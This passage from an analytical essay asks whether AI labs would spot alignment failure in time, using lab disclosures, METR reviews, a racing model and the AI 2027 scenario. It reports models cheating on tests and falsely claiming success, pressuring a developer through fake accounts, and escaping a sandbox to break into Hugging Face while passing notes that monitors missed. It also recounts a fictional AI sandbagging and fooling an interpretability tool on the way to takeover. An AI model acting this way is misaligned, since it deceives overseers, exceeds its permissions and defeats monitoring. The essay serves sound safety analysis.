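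Greenblatt agreed that current AIs were very unlikely to be scheming but found this less reassuring, because he had already expected scheming to be rare at this stage. Another commenter suggested that the more dangerous problem might come after developers had fixed the overselling. AIs could then be trying their best and still make mistakes on the hardest alignment questions, with fewer signs that anything was wrong.

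Evidence from newer models is mixed. One commenter found that Claude Opus 4.7, released a few days after the post, was less likely to do only part of a task. But Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These tests are deliberately extreme, since a model can appear to succeed only by cheating.

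Better behaviour can also be hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to try to pressure a real developer into accepting harmful code. Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the newer models recognising that they were being tested. Improved training would suggest that the models also behave better in real use, but if they recognised the test, the results are little evidence of how they behave outside it.

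### Would anyone recognise failure in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the field of AI alignment is too immature for researchers to recognise a failure before it is fatal. They compare it to alchemy, whose practitioners had recipes and hopeful theories but didn't understand their materials well enough to know what would work. Alchemists could learn from most of their failures, but if an alignment method failed on a system able to take over, nobody would get another try.

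Yudkowsky and Soares don't think labs can rely on AIs to solve alignment, because they think the job would take an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and nobody could safely trust such an AI before alignment was solved. They expect that a human-level AI would admit it couldn't do the job, "if it was being honest with you". Greenblatt's experience suggests that a lab shouldn't count on that admission, at least from AIs like today's.

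Joshua Clymer replied that no AI would have to align something vastly smarter than itself. He thinks it would be enough to start with agents that people could trust with year-long research projects, then hand over the work one generation at a time. The work would get harder to check, but the AIs would also do more of the checking. Clymer considers it an open question whether the first such agents would scheme, and thinks the arguments are too messy to justify the book's confidence.

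One critic answered that more capable systems may bring different kinds of problems, so experience with one generation might not prepare a lab for the next. Learning to stop a model from making up facts, for example, does little to stop it from flattering people. The critic compared alignment to computer security, where engineers keep fixing old vulnerabilities while new features introduce others.

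Clymer's reply is a good answer to the claim that the first AI researchers would have to be superhuman geniuses, but it is less convincing on the worry about recognising failure. More checking helps only if the checkers catch what the original researchers missed, and AIs with similar training may miss the same things. In the example of the ten studies, adding ten more from the same source made almost no difference. The alchemy comparison also has limits, since researchers can now measure some alignment failures and reduce them reliably. The two sides disagree about whether that progress will extend to systems that could take over.

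### What METR found in Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's record shows that a lab can miss problems even when it is looking for them. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which the company found after assembling material to share with METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

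These were failures of monitoring and safeguards, which are easier to check than a theory of alignment. Anthropic could correct them because it eventually found the missing transcripts and the faulty filter. An unsound assumption in a safety assessment might not leave such concrete evidence.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but warned that the evaluations might not reveal some misaligned reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research.

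In an October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as the models improve.

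The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, and Anthropic may have had better evidence that the reviewers didn't see. But Anthropic now knows that outside experts consider its case inadequate. If it relied on the same case for a much more capable model, it could less easily say afterwards that it had simply been mistaken.

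## How competition could lead a lab to proceed despite known risks

A lab that knows its safety evidence is weak can wait for stronger evidence, but a rival may get ahead in the meantime. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how much risk competitors would accept to avoid losing.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team with capability 1.0 and safety level 0.8 scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety level 0.3, which scores 0.3. The winner's AI then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

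The stronger team wouldn't accept losing, though. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level in equilibrium equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the lead is 0.4, so at e = 1 the stronger team cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.4. Even a rival that took no precautions could then only tie with it. The stronger team wins, with a 60% risk of disaster. If its lead were only 0.1, the risk would be 90%.

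Suppose instead that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and that each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that value is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

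The formulas give these risks of disaster at e = 1:

| Teams and highest possible capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases. A higher µ makes it safer, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. Lower enmity also makes it safer, and halving it would reduce the risks in the top row to 0%, 56% and 42%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know more about capabilities.

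In the model, every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so no team can sincerely misjudge it. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement but leave it out. A real lab might think its safety level was 0.9 when it was 0.3, and so run a 70% risk of disaster while believing it was 10%. The model does show that teams could knowingly run enormous risks even if they all wanted to avoid a disaster.

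### What people at the labs believe

Some people think the real race already looks like this. Thomas Larsen, an AI forecaster, told Axios, "We're currently on track for this really scary status quo." He and his colleagues want an international deal that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). People at the labs have also asked for government-backed rules because, according to experts cited by Fortune (July 2026), a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

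Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The article appeared less than a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported in September that he also favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

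Pachocki's statement shows that a senior person at OpenAI knew its methods were inadequate for where it was heading. It doesn't quite show that OpenAI was knowingly cutting corners, because "for much longer" implies he may have thought the current pace was still acceptable. His support for rules that bind everyone suggests he thought rivals affected OpenAI's pace.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

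These employees believe the risk is serious, but the companies haven't released the models in question. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If so, a company could knowingly take a risk by continuing to use and train such a model, even if it never sells it. The report is strong evidence of alarm and disagreement within the labs, but weaker evidence of what their executives believe.

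Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has given talks to employees of AI companies. He said they go through a "continuous process of conflicted feelings", asking whether they should stop and whether they are the good guys. Mills (2026) also reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and that Goldman Sachs expected the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years. Investors will want a return on that money, so a lab would have some reason to hurry even without a close rival.

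### Safeguards that were missing inside the labs

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. Gioino (2026) reported in *We can't trust them completely* that the agents had passed notes to one another for months beforehand, and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic also acknowledged that in the three incidents it disclosed that month, its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

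Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that missing cybersecurity safeguards and too little adversarial testing were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, without saying which. He also thought the safety tests that labs publish might not reflect how they use their models.

OpenAI knew it had switched off its own safeguards, but it apparently believed the test environment was secure. It hadn't noticed the evidence against this in the agents' notes. A lab testing a model's hacking ability has a good reason to turn off safeguards that would make the model refuse, but much less reason to run the test without good monitoring. The incident therefore looks more like carelessness and misplaced trust than a decision to accept a danger OpenAI understood. Gioino's account doesn't establish whether OpenAI would have been more careful without competitors.

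### A withdrawn promise and three delays

Competition had a clearer influence on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause capabilities progress if certain conditions were met. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, cites this as an example of competitive pressure weakening safety policy. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter in November.

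If Zarkesh is right, then without competition Anthropic might have kept the promise. Dropping it gives Anthropic more freedom to continue if it ever concludes that a model is dangerous, but doesn't show that Anthropic had reached that conclusion about any particular model.

Labs have also slowed down when they didn't have to. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

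OpenAI accepted a real setback in September when it paused to deal with a known danger, which counts against the view that competition always leads labs to proceed despite known risks. But the pause lasted only eleven days and followed an escape that nobody could dispute.

Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of caution because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and it paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

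Anthropic's six-week delay may make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. This is probably partly because smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic may still learn something useful in that time, but we can't infer from this delay whether it would accept one long enough to lose its lead.

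### How *AI 2027* combines the two routes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that both trusts flawed alignment evidence and knowingly cuts corners. OpenBrain uses AI agents for most of its research. One of them, Agent-3, isn't scheming, but it tries to produce work that looks good to OpenBrain, and the staff trust that work too much. With Agent-3's help, they build Agent-4, which does scheme. OpenBrain fails to align Agent-4 partly because it can't tell success from failure, and partly because its leaders aren't willing to give up enough capability for safety.

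The safety team then finds three kinds of evidence against Agent-4. Adding random noise to a model should make it perform worse, but it makes Agent-4 better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover even during unrelated work. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming.

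None of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming. AI systems often respond to small changes in ways that nobody can explain. The probes also give false alarms, and Agent-4 has legitimate reasons to think about deception during alignment research. The experiments show only that OpenBrain could miss a schemer. Some staff argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm while Agent-3 was monitoring it in a secure data centre.

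The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until it knows more. But DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the US government and OpenBrain set up a joint committee to oversee the project. Worried researchers tell the committee that there is a serious chance of AI takeover. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

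In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and the warning signs disappear, so its leaders are "all-too-easily convinced" that they have dealt with the risk. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives the committee the evidence it wants, including a tool for reading AI thoughts that passes every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. When China offers major concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask why they should stop when they are winning, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

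In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its own fears. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, and brings in dozens of outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies, which contradict one another and reveal that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries that could have helped people align it. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, so the government protects OpenBrain's lead by giving it most of its American rivals' computing power.

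In the race ending, people knowingly accept a serious risk, and many of them later sincerely believe that they have fixed it. Because China is close behind, they are less willing to stop and more willing to believe that they don't need to. The catastrophe would look like a sincere error to someone who examined only what OpenBrain's leaders believed after the retraining, but those leaders had overruled a clear warning a few weeks earlier.

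This is fiction, though Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first because they found it more plausible, then looked for the most likely way for people to keep control from the same starting point. The identical vote counts therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a real committee would be to stop.

In July 2025, the writers pushed back their median date for AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding work by a year and a half, and in November they stressed that they didn't know when AI would match people at most work. These changes affect when the story might happen more than how. In early 2026, AI Futures' follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gave OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. In the race model, a smaller lead would mean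 fewer precautions. The follow-up also reconsidered whether OpenBrain would manage to shut Agent-4 down.

### Would a clear warning be enough?

OpenBrain's committee has only ambiguous evidence, and better evidence might persuade a real lab to stop. In the comments on *The case against AI control research*, one reader suggested that AIs more capable than today's, but still controllable, could produce convincing evidence that racing to superintelligence is dangerous. The reader expected people who believed that evidence to be more cautious, except to the extent that each lab thought it would be safer than its rivals. That exception is large, because a lab that thought so could accept the warning and treat it as a reason to build superintelligence first.

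Shlegeris replied that acting cautiously would also be easier without an escaped AI to fight. The reader wondered whether an escaped AI weak enough to bargain with might frighten people more than successful control would. They worried that control techniques could work so well that nobody saw a convincing demonstration of the danger, and might even make labs overconfident. Shlegeris agreed that people would be scared, but thought the pressure of an arms race would matter more.

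Another commenter similarly worried that preventing small disasters might prevent the alarm people need to avoid a large one. Shlegeris pointed out that this objection would also apply to alignment research, and that control could help labs catch an AI misbehaving. The commenter accepted this, but recalled an "unfortunately convincing" argument that a company might keep using a model even after catching it trying to do something very bad.

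This year's incidents have partly tested these predictions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training, and people at the labs called for rules that would slow everyone down. OpenAI also released a much more capable model within two months. The warning changed how the labs acted, but they have not yet had to choose between heeding a warning and staying competitive.

### How competition affects what people believe

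Zarkesh thinks competition changed how people at Anthropic saw their work. He believes the company began with a sincere concern for safety and still attracts altruistic people. But if they think Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable.

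In Zarkesh's account, this reasoning also gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of its competitors. The more it trusts OpenAI, the harder it becomes to justify its own speed on safety grounds. He also says that employees who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work might do harm. He says he didn't appreciate how much these pressures had affected his own reasoning until he left.

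People who reason this way sincerely believe what they say, but competition has helped shape their beliefs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity between teams is fixed from the start and makes them take more risks. Zarkesh describes a company whose enmity grows because it needs to justify racing, which then gives it more reason to race.

His letter is one former employee's interpretation, and he may have his own reasons to think he was right to leave. He credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including the training delay and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. He mostly describes beliefs about strategy and rivals. Employees could be biased about whether Anthropic should lead the race and still judge a particular model's safety fairly, though it would be surprising if the same pressures had no effect on that judgement.

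Zarkesh thinks OpenAI's recent decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text, could help labs agree on a common pace. Labs usually guard these figures closely, and he calls the disclosure "a true olive branch". But it could also be dangerous, because in the race model, knowing how close a rival is can lead a team to cut its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues recognised this conflict, noting that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

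Agreement would be difficult. Perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, and OpenAI may favour it partly because it would help OpenAI compete. Anthropic could find reasonable objections to this or almost any other measure. Zarkesh worries that even Anthropic may be unable to tell whether it is objecting because a proposal is flawed or because accepting it would mean losing its lead.
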